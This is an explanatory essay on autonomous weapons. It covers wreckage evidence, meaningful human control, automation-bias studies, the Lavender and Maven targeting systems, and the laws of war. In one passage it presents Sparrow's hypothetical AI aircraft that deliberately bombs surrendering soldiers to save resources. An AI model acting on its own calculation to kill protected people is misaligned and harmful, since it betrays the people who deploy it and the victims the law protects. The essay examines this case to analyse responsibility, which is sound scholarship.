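In a September 2026 statement on the United Nations talks, Human Rights Watch cited "growing reports" that armies already use autonomous weapons, without describing a particular case. Drones are now common in the wars of Sudan and the Middle East, but heavy use doesn't show that they select their own targets, and neither does flying in swarms. Israel used an AI-guided group of drones in Gaza in May 2021, and such a group could belong to the third grade or just pool video for human operators. Telling these apart requires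 evidence about individual strikes, of the kind Ukrainian investigators have begun to collect.

### What wreckage can prove

A drone's parts show what it might have been able to do. The same camera and fast computer could be used for navigation, terminal guidance or target selection. In August 2026, for example, Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin computer module in Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. The module suggests that the missile uses AI, but is not enough on its own to establish what for.

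If a drone's software can be read, a list of object types in the code, like the one in the Molniya's, shows that the developers meant the drone to recognise those objects. It doesn't necessarily show whether the crew had switched that function on for a given flight.

Evidence of human approval is the hardest thing to recover. An operator's approval reaches the drone as a brief signal that leaves no mark on the airframe. A record may survive in the drone's memory, if the explosion doesn't destroy it, or on the operator's computer, which the enemy holds. Even if a wreck contains a working radio, investigators usually cannot tell whether a human used it to approve the attack or jamming had already cut the link.

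A wreck without a radio is much more informative, because nobody could have approved the strike after launch. But investigators have to be sure that the drone never had a radio, rather than one that was destroyed in the blast, which is why drones that fail to explode are so useful to them. They also have to judge what counts as a control link. The V2U's parts list includes an ordinary Wi-Fi and Bluetooth adapter, but this need not contradict Bondar's finding, since such adapters normally work over short distances and could be used to load data before take-off. Fibre-optic drones can carry video and commands through a cable without any radio signal, so radio silence proves autonomy only if there was no cable either.

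The wreck may still not show what a human chose before launch. A drone sent to destroy one particular building could have the same parts and much the same code as one sent to find any building of that type, and differ only in its mission file. Outsiders could not make even these checks in Libya, because the panel published almost no technical detail about the drones it called autonomous.

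## What human control over an attack requires

Governments broadly agree that humans must keep some control over the use of force, but they disagree about what that control requires. Even a complete record of human approval would not show whether a human had controlled the attack, because an operator can approve an attack without knowing what the target is. A commander may also know very well what a weapon will hit without approving each shot.

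### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many states call the standard they want "meaningful human control". *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum by Article 36 for diplomats in Geneva, explains that the word "meaningful" is there because having a person in the loop is not enough if she simply presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. It also says that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without any human control.

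The memorandum applies the idea to an existing weapon, an artillery shell with its own sensors. A commander chooses an area and fires. The shell searches the area for a signal such as the heat of a tank engine and hits the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. Nobody approves the particular target. The commander controls the attack by knowing the target profile, choosing a small search area, and firing while her information about the area is still accurate.

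The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 worked the phrase out in more detail for the 2016 meeting in Geneva. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, they list four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the weapon and the place where it will operate
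- human action at the right time, with a chance to intervene
- people who will answer for the outcome

Roff and Moyes want humans to exercise this control over each attack. In their view, a general who approves a campaign has not controlled the attacks within it, and a weapon must not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They base this on the duty of precautions, which falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack.

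They also concede that the law does not define how far a single attack may extend in space or time. If an army could call a week of drone hunting across a province one attack, one approval would cover all of it.

Others have used "meaningful human control" to mean different things. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* separates control over the weapon, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) and over individual attacks. The Harpy's crew members control the weapon by deciding when and where to launch it, but they do not choose which radar it hits. Whether they control the attack depends on how much they know about the radars in the area.

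### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to explain why such elements would make anyone responsible for what a weapon does. The two Delft philosophers borrowed from a theory of free will, which holds that people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he ought to help a person in danger on the street but be unable to go out, so his behaviour does not respond to that reason. The philosophers applied the same test to the people, software and weapon together.

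Their *tracking* condition requires this combination to respond to humans' relevant moral reasons and to the facts behind them. If children are near the target, the system has to detect them, and if their presence gives the commander a reason to hold fire, the weapon must not fire. It has to do this across the situations that might arise, so a lucky result does not count. A network that recognises vehicles by their backgrounds, as in Shaya's radar experiment, fails the condition even when its labels are right.

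The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. A person can be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, a commander could be responsible for an attack that nobody could stop if she knew that when she launched the weapon.

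A soldier who presses a button when a light comes on is in the loop but may meet neither condition, while an unsupervised weapon could meet both. An army can also have full control over a massacre, so meeting the conditions does not make a weapon good.

It is harder to say whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons to come from designers, commanders, lawmakers or others, who may disagree, and they don't specify how reliably a system must respond to them. Their account therefore gives an inspector no threshold for passing a weapon. It is more useful for identifying reasons that a system fails to respond to. For example, software that cannot recognise surrender does not respond to one of the strongest reasons for holding fire. That reason will hardly ever arise when a weapon is used against incoming missiles over open sea, so a much cruder weapon can be under control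 there.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Commanders can therefore make up for some of what a weapon cannot perceive by choosing where and how to use it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues turned this into a practical scheme in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written for the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They see the main problem as unpredictability. Something in the surroundings triggers the weapon, so its user does not know exactly what, when or where it will hit. They say the user should be reasonably certain of the effects and exercise judgement and intent in each attack. They divide the measures that help into three kinds.

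| What people control | Typical measures | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Limits on target type, area, operating time and blast; automatic shutdown outside those limits | A civilian object may match the target profile |
| The surroundings | Use only where there are no civilians; exclusion zones, fences, warnings | Civilians are hard to keep out of populated areas |
| Supervision | An operator who watches and can veto an attack or switch the weapon off | Attention lapses, and radio links fail |

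No single kind of control is enough in every case. Armies fenced and marked minefields, for example, but this did too little to protect civilians, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Boulanin and colleagues think the right combination depends on the weapon, the place and the user. They expect supervision or direct remote control to be necessary in all circumstances when the targets are people, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings may occasionally make supervision unnecessary if the targets are objects.

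Supervision also takes many people. The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of humans needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. Armies hope to have one operator direct many drones, which is far fewer people than the researchers considered safe, though their formula may be too strict for newer machines.

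### The American standard

The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A commander exercises judgment when she decides that a particular weapon suits a particular place and time. Under meaningful human control, she must also be able to foresee and limit what the weapon does there. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government argued that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not involve controlling the weapon by hand.

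A flexible standard is useful because a ship's gun firing at missiles and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. But "appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", and the army that wants to use the weapon decides what is appropriate, though it has to put most new autonomous weapons through a senior review. Boulanin and colleagues think that both phrases imply a need for some human control, and that governments differ mainly over when and how humans should exercise it. Defining either phrase probably matters more than choosing between them.

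### Approving each shot

Some weapons can be under human control without a human approving every shot, although many people define control that way. The crew of a Phalanx doesn't approve each burst, but they know that almost nothing except a missile will meet their targeting criteria, and they can switch the gun off. That seems to be enough control by any of the accounts above.

Some scholars still insist that a human decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro for this view. It is more plausible than requiring a decision before each shot, because one attack may involve many shots, and it is most plausible when the targets are people. A soldier can choose to spare an enemy she sees even when the law allows her to shoot. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an unsupervised weapon removes that discretion, and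 that programming the weapon to hold fire at a white flag would not restore it.

Human approval of an attack can also be too little control. If a human merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, Boulanin and colleagues regard the weapon as in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Officials probably like the question of whether a person is in the loop because it is easy to ask and answer, but it is better to ask how much that person knows and how much time they have.

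### Ten minutes or four hours

A hypothetical example shows how much a time limit can reduce the risk to civilians. A commander sends a loitering munition over a road junction to attack military lorries, just after scouts have confirmed that no civilian lorries are there. Civilian lorries that match the target profile enter the area at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. If they arrive independently and the rate stays constant, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − exp(−0.5*t*).

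The chance that a civilian lorry turns up is 8% during a ten-minute flight, 39% during one hour and 86% during four hours. The munition, its software and its target profile are the same in each case, but a commander who launches it for four hours should expect a lorry to turn up. To keep the chance below 5%, she would have to limit the flight to about six minutes.

The size of the search area has much the same effect. If the commander doubles the area and traffic is equally heavy throughout, lorries arrive twice as often, and the chance for ten minutes rises from 8% to 15%. A time limit therefore does little to keep that chance low unless the area is limited too.

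A cap on the number of attacks limits how many mistakes a munition can make, but not the chance that its first attack is a mistake. Suppose matching military lorries arrive at 2 an hour and matching civilian lorries at 0.5 an hour, and the munition waits as long as necessary and attacks the first match. The chance that this lorry is civilian is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20%, with or without a cap of one attack.

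Real traffic is less regular than the formula assumes. Lorries travel in convoys, and a battle may send a whole village onto the road at once. The commander needs a recent estimate of the traffic, and the munition should not stay airborne longer than that estimate is likely to remain accurate. An arrival also does not always lead to a strike, because an operator watching the junction might call off the attack.

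### Twenty seconds for each target

Suppose that a human must approve every attack, and that a program sends one operator 180 proposals an hour. She has 20 seconds for each one to look at the picture, work out what the object is, check for civilians nearby and decide. Over an eight-hour shift, she would receive 1,440 proposals.

If a proper check takes two minutes, one operator can do 30 an hour. To check every proposal, the army would need six operators or a program that sends a sixth as many proposals. Otherwise, the one operator will leave most proposals unanswered or approve many without properly checking them.

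The accuracy of the proposals also matters. In the earlier example of 20 fighters among 1,000 people, 72% of the flags at the looser threshold were wrong. At that rate, the operator would have to reject about 130 of the 180 proposals she receives every hour.

Twenty seconds is sometimes enough time to approve a strike. An officer may need less if the target is a column of tanks in an empty desert, and can also approve a strike quickly if colleagues have spent all morning checking it. Hurried approval is still a warning sign, and the next step is to find out who checked the target and when.

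### The Patriot shootdowns

People supervise machines badly even without so many proposals. Boulanin and colleagues describe three common failures. Operators may trust the machine too much (automation bias). They may trust it too little and override it when it is right. They may also lose track of what is happening and be unable to catch up when they suddenly have to intervene.

They attribute two shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to the last of these. American batteries of Patriot, a highly automated air-defence missile system, destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all. A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's display had shown the aircraft as a missile coming straight at the crew. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, so having humans make the decision did not prevent the machine's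 error from leading to the aircraft's loss.

John Hawley, a specialist in human-machine interaction at the US Army Research Laboratory, recounted that the Patriot commander asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment when the work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More training in pressing buttons would not solve that problem. Hawley recommended teaching operators how the system works, where its limits are and when to doubt it.

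Too little trust in a machine can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule requiring operators to be more sceptical of machines would have made this error more likely.

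These cases show how supervision fails but not how often, because nobody has compared them with the many hours in which crews supervised such systems without an accident. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which also examines air-defence incidents, argues that training, design and better procedures can reduce the problem. Greater accuracy alone may not help, because an operator who has repeatedly seen the machine get cases right has little reason to check the next one closely. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

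### Experiments on automation bias

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with the picture partly hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

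Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among people with a middling background, and 16% among those who knew most. Trust in the AI apparently rose with a little knowledge and fell with more. This measure counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so it shows how much people relied on the AI but not how often they were wrong to do so.

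In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 finished it. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

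The difference is encouraging, but training may not have caused it. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The cadets were also volunteers, tested three years after the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

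The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That rejection rate looks doubtful because the total seems to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's, and keeping a right answer that the AI agrees with is not rejecting its advice. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, about 45% of them with AI advice, would produce about 1,580 trials before any were excluded, and the paper counts 1,592. The same problem would make automation bias look rarer than it is, because people who already shared the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

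Another reason real operators may do worse than the cadets is that an operator approving strikes usually sees the machine's proposal first, whereas the cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. Even if the operator with 130 wrong proposals an hour let through 8.3% of them, as the cadets did, she would approve about 11 wrongful attacks every hour.

A better screen might hide the machine's label until she has identified the object herself. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that designs work best when they make people check the output independently. Boulanin and colleagues report that people stay more alert when they are searching for something than when they are watching a machine search. But independent checking is slower, and armies buy this software largely to save time.

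### Lavender in Gaza and Maven in the war with Iran

The problem of nominal approval is most acute with decision-support systems, because they can propose targets much faster than people can investigate them. Israel has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. According to Kahn and colleagues, they recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers, who said the Israeli army relied heavily on Lavender's lists of suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

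Relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. This would change who was responsible without making the strikes any more accurate. If commanders accepted a threshold at which many civilians were marked as targets, the fault would lie in their policy, and training against automation bias would not fix it. Kahn and colleagues also note that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and what they looked at, could settle much of the dispute, but the army holds them.

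The main American system is Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help staff find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, about 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Information that had once taken hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

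On this account commanders still made the decisions, which is consistent with American policy on human judgment. Speed does not show that they decided badly, because software can save hours of copying and forwarding, and staff could spend some of those hours on checks. But a hundredfold cut in staff also removes many people who might have noticed a mistake. Public accounts of Maven describe its speed and output, which are weak evidence of human control. The number of proposals commanders rejected would be better evidence. If they rejected almost none out of thousands, either the proposals were extraordinarily good or the approval was a formality.

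*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it. This is partly right, but over-reliance does harm only when the machine is wrong, so the software's errors matter as much as its users' habits.

### Whether "meaningful" is too vague to enforce

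Critics have called the phrase "meaningful human control" vague almost since it appeared. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, from 2025, still describes it as relatively vague and contested in law. If one army can claim meaningful control after ten minutes of checking and another after ten seconds, a rule requiring it restrains neither.

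Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" answer that they left it open on purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that helped governments talk to each other, though they also wanted to give it more precise content. Article 36 (2016) presented it as a way to structure the debate rather than a conclusion. Roff and Moyes thought that diplomats fixated on the word "meaningful", which to them only indicated that the necessary control still had to be defined. That is a fair defence of a slogan in 2016, but a treaty needs the definition.

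Much of this control can be exercised through limits like those in the lorry example. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) recounts that the draft rules before the UN talks in September 2026 included restrictions on target type, area, time, scale and number of engagements. Investigators could check such limits against a weapon's mission file or its flight, which they could not do with a commander's state of mind.

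The limits still need numbers, but no single number suits every place. A ten-minute limit may be harmless over open sea but far too long beside a market. A treaty could require each army to set limits for every mission and record its reasons. Courts or inspectors could then judge whether the limits were reasonable. Lawyers are used to inexact standards, since armies are already expected to apply proportionality, which is no more exact than "meaningful" control.

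Limiting the types of target means a commander has to make fewer estimates about local conditions. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A commander would then not need to estimate how many civilians might resemble fighters, because the weapon could not target either, but she would still have to consider who might be near the tank.

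Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign statement to the UN talks, calls the user's understanding of the weapon a key component of meaningful human control. Limits do not guarantee that understanding, and it is harder to inspect than they are, but records provide some evidence of it. Training records show what operators learned about the weapon's errors, and approval logs show how long they spent on each target and how often they refused. If one operator approved 1,440 attacks in an eight-hour shift and rejected none, a court could doubt that she had controlled them even without an exact definition of "meaningful".

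## Whether the laws of war already cover these weapons

No treaty in force deals with autonomous weapons as a class, so a court that doubted an operator's control over one would have to judge her by general rules. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reaffirmed that international humanitarian law covers the development and use of such weapons, and hardly anyone disputes this. Governments and lawyers disagree about what the law requires when a weapon selects its own targets, and about whether the existing rules are enough.

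### A turret on a road

Suppose a commander sets up a gun turret beside a road leading to her base. At six in the evening, soldiers close the road, scouts report it empty, and she has the turret switched on until dawn. It may fire at any vehicle or armed person approaching the base, while an operator watches the video and can stop it. At nine, the enemy jams the radio link, but the turret keeps working because its designers did not make it hold fire when the link drops. At ten, shelling drives people out of a nearby village and onto the road. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) describes a similar case, in which fleeing villagers carry machetes for protection and an automatic gun identifies them as a threat.

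The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions fall on people, so it matters when an attack begins. In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, because humans must make the legal judgements and can only make them before that point. Others date the start of the attack differently. If it began only when someone approached the weapon, no human would be there to make the judgements when they were required.

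| Time | What a human must judge |
|---|---|
| Six o'clock, activation | Whether everything that could trigger a strike before dawn would be a lawful target; whether civilians near it might suffer excessive harm; whether another weapon or a shorter watch would spare them |
| Six to nine, link working | Whether to stop the turret because a target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive |
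| After nine, link lost | Whether anything else can still stop the turret or keep civilians away |

To comply with the rule of distinction, the commander has to consider every strike the turret could make within its arc before dawn. She only has to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, but these clearly include people fleeing a battle along the nearest road, and a barrier will not stop them. If she could expect civilians to match the target profile, the ICRC would regard switching on the turret as an indiscriminate attack.

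Proportionality is harder to judge in advance. At six the commander cannot know whether the turret will fire at a lone scout or at an ammunition lorry with a family car behind it. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that the military advantage must be assessed over an attack as a whole. If the whole night counted as one attack, the commander could weigh the safety of the entire base against the death of each family. The ICRC would let her combine strikes only if they are related, as when several drones attack the radars of one air-defence system. Each strike by a turret firing at unrelated targets as they arrive would therefore need its own justification.

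The duty to take precautions may rule out the turret altogether. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If sentries at the barrier could have shouted warnings and looked at faces, the commander may have had to use them instead of the turret. If she had a choice of turrets, she may have had to choose one that someone could switch off quickly.

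Since jamming is common, she also had to decide at six whether the turret could lawfully run alone until dawn. Her duty to stop an unlawful attack continues even if the button stops working. If she hears at ten that villagers are on the road, she must do whatever is feasible, such as sending a soldier to cut the power or warning the villagers by loudspeaker. If nothing is feasible, whether she met her legal obligations depends on the judgement she made at six.

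### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them. Any party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers look at normal or expected use, so they might approve an automated turret for a fenced strip of desert and reject it for a road that villagers use.

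More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and South Korea. The United States, Israel, Turkey, India and Iran are not. Article 36 of the protocol, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, therefore covers Kalashnikov's module but not the Turkish army's purchase of a Kargu-2. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires the other states outside the protocol to do so. The ICRC considers reviews critical for every state because an army must be able to fight lawfully with the weapons it buys.

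Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons. It does not have to publish the result, and no outside inspector checks it. There is no public record of Russian lawyers reviewing Kalashnikov's module.

Software updates make weapons reviews harder still. A reviewer who approves an artillery shell can expect the next ten thousand to behave the same way. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again whenever a change affects how it selects or engages targets. With a neural network, even a helpful change can have side effects, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani found when they retrained detectors for darkness. An army that updated a turret every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year. If each review required 3,000 error-free trials, as in the earlier example, the army would have to run 78,000 trials a year for one model of turret in one set of conditions.

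If a turret kept learning on guard duty, neither its legal review nor its acceptance tests would cover what it learned there. The ICRC thinks weapons that learn in use are probably indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

### The Martens clause

Some supporters of a ban rely on the Martens clause, an older and vaguer rule. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899 to settle a dispute over civilians who resist an occupying army. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers a case.

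On the narrowest reading, the Martens Clause means only that custom still binds states when no treaty applies. Many lawyers go a little further and use it to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be illegal without breaking any other rule. Human Rights Watch has argued that autonomous weapons fail this test because machines lack compassion and because opinion polls and public appeals show widespread revulsion. The American law professor Michael Schmitt has replied that the clause exists to fill gaps, and that treaties and custom already govern attacks with these weapons.

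In the International Court of Justice's 1996 case on nuclear weapons, Russia argued that later treaties had made the Martens Clause obsolete. The judges disagreed and called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but they did not use it to declare nuclear weapons illegal in every case. No international court has outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone.

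The Martens Clause would be a weak basis for a ban. Public conscience is hard to measure, since people's answers to a poll depend on whether it describes a turret shooting at missiles or at people. The clause is more useful against the argument that anything no treaty forbids is allowed. The ICRC leaves the clause outside the scope of its position paper, so its legal case there depends on the ordinary rules.

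### Old rules or new ones

Those who think existing law is sufficient emphasise that it applies whatever the technology. An attack on civilians is illegal whichever weapon is used, and armies brought guided missiles and armed drones into service under the same rules. If the turret cannot tell villagers from attackers, using it on that road is already unlawful. If a future turret can tell them apart, a ban might take away a weapon that complies with the law better than frightened soldiers do. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) thinks a ban this early would be unfortunate for that reason, though she wants new rules on liability. Pacholska rejects the idea that military AI has developed in a "regulatory vacuum" and argues that the hard legal questions about mistaken attacks are older than AI. Russia and the United States have both argued that existing law is sufficient.

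The ICRC agrees with much of this. It accepts that the law is technology-neutral, and says that a rigorous national review should already produce many of the limits it wants. Its complaint is that governments derive different limits from the same rules. One may require the commander to answer for every possible strike, while another is satisfied with a tested turret and a closed road. In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) wrote that existing law "does not provide all the answers", and that it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. The treaty it proposes would do the following:

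- ban weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- ban weapons designed or used to target people
- restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, with limits on duration, area and number of attacks
- require supervision and a way to switch the weapon off as far as feasible, and otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it

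The turret on the road would be illegal under this treaty because it fires at people. A version that fired only at tanks could legally guard a road that civilians could not reach. But the position paper does not require an unsupervised weapon to disable itself as soon as its link drops, so the commander's problem at nine o'clock would partly remain.

Land mines are the best evidence that general rules can fail. The duty of distinction already applied to mines, but states still found it necessary to restrict them in 1980 and to require fencing, monitoring and limited lifetimes in 1996, a year before the ban on anti-personnel mines. Mines also show the limits of treaties. Russia, the United States and China never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it. The ICRC prefers the example of blinding lasers, which states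 banned in 1995 before any army had used them in battle. Autonomous weapons differ because armies already use them against objects, and if Kokhanovskyy's account of his "Terminator mode" test is true, at least one company has tried them against people.

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons needs tighter wording. Parts of the position paper are about software that changes after activation, but its list of weapons likely to be unpredictable includes those that "incorporate machine learning". That covers nearly every weapon that recognises objects by camera, even if its network does not change after leaving the factory. The ICRC also doubts that a commander can rely on probabilities to predict complex swarms. Artillery officers routinely rely on probabilities, because shells scatter around an aiming point in a known pattern. A network's errors are harder to predict, but that is a reason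 to demand good measurements from similar conditions, not to treat every trained network as too unpredictable to use.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's argument for a ban on targeting people begins with the point that a person's legal status depends on conduct and intention. Its paper gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. A camera would record the same theft in both cases, and the protocol requires that he be presumed a civilian in case of doubt.

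The same problem arises with people who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier lowering his rifle to surrender may move much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France are among those that treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada consider it a request to talk. The commander does not choose a particular person to attack at a particular time, so she cannot check whether a target is wounded or surrendering when she activates the weapon, and the target profile is unlikely to make that distinction. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It adds that many of them used together might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

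A fenced border strip is a good test of this reasoning. Hardly any civilians go there, so the problem of recognising them nearly disappears, but the problem of recognising surrender remains. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border to defect while his own side shot at him. A turret that fired at every human figure would have treated him as an attacker. So even the most favourable setting supports the ICRC's argument about surrender, though it gives less support to its argument about civilians.

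The best objection is that gunners shelling a trench from ten kilometres away cannot see whether someone in it has raised his hands either, yet the law does not forbid them to fire. It protects those whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as surrendering. An army might use the same excuse for a turret, but the turret has a camera pointed at the man, and a guard in its place would have seen his hands. On the ICRC's view of precautions, the army should not be able to use that excuse, because it chose to remove the guard. This answer is weaker if the alternative to an autonomous drone is a barrage that would kill everyone in the trench anyway.

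The ICRC gives no error rates for machines or soldiers, and soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering. Its argument shows that present technology poses a serious risk, which is a good reason for a precautionary ban. It does not prove that every future weapon of this kind would break existing law, which is partly why the ICRC asks for a new rule. In its August 2026 working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC added that such weapons might spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. That danger would remain even if the software became very good at recognising surrender on a battlefield.

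### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

If the turret kills villagers, their relatives will want to know who is responsible. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argued that there may be no good answer if the weapon is sufficiently autonomous. Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

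Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the machine itself could be blamed for the attack. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish her. The machine cannot be held responsible, because punishment requires a being that can suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to be blamed.

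He thinks a war cannot be just unless someone can be held responsible for each death, since otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". An army that uses these machines therefore wrongs either the victims, by holding nobody responsible, or the officer, by punishing her for something she could not control. He concludes that using the machines is unethical.

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine with something like its own aims. He says a merely unpredictable weapon may be close enough to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk of a miss. The turret on the road is much closer to artillery than to Sparrow's aircraft. It matches camera data to a profile that people wrote and has no reasons for shooting villagers, and a commander chose where and when it would operate. Sparrow's dilemma does not apply to the commander if she could have foreseen the deaths,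 but part of it does if she could not.

Other philosophers have tried to find someone to blame even for Sparrow's aircraft. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command, in which many people share responsibility. That suits the way armies work, but if blame is split into small shares, nobody may bear enough to justify a trial. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the machines in advance. A minister who did so would have a strong motive for caution, but her promise would not make her guilty of a crime, because criminal courts punish people for what they did or failed to do.

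### Command responsibility and recklessness

Command responsibility, which makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, is hard to apply to an autonomous turret. As Human Rights Watch (2015) explained, a superior is liable only if she knew or should have known of a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A turret has no criminal intent, so it cannot commit a crime for her to prevent, and she cannot punish a machine. Crootof adds that courts expect some alarming information to have reached the commander, and that it is unclear what would count. If one turret has shot a farmer, that should put commanders on notice about every turret running the same software, because the others are likely to make the same mistake. But this helps only with later killings, and the doctrine would still lack a guilty subordinate.
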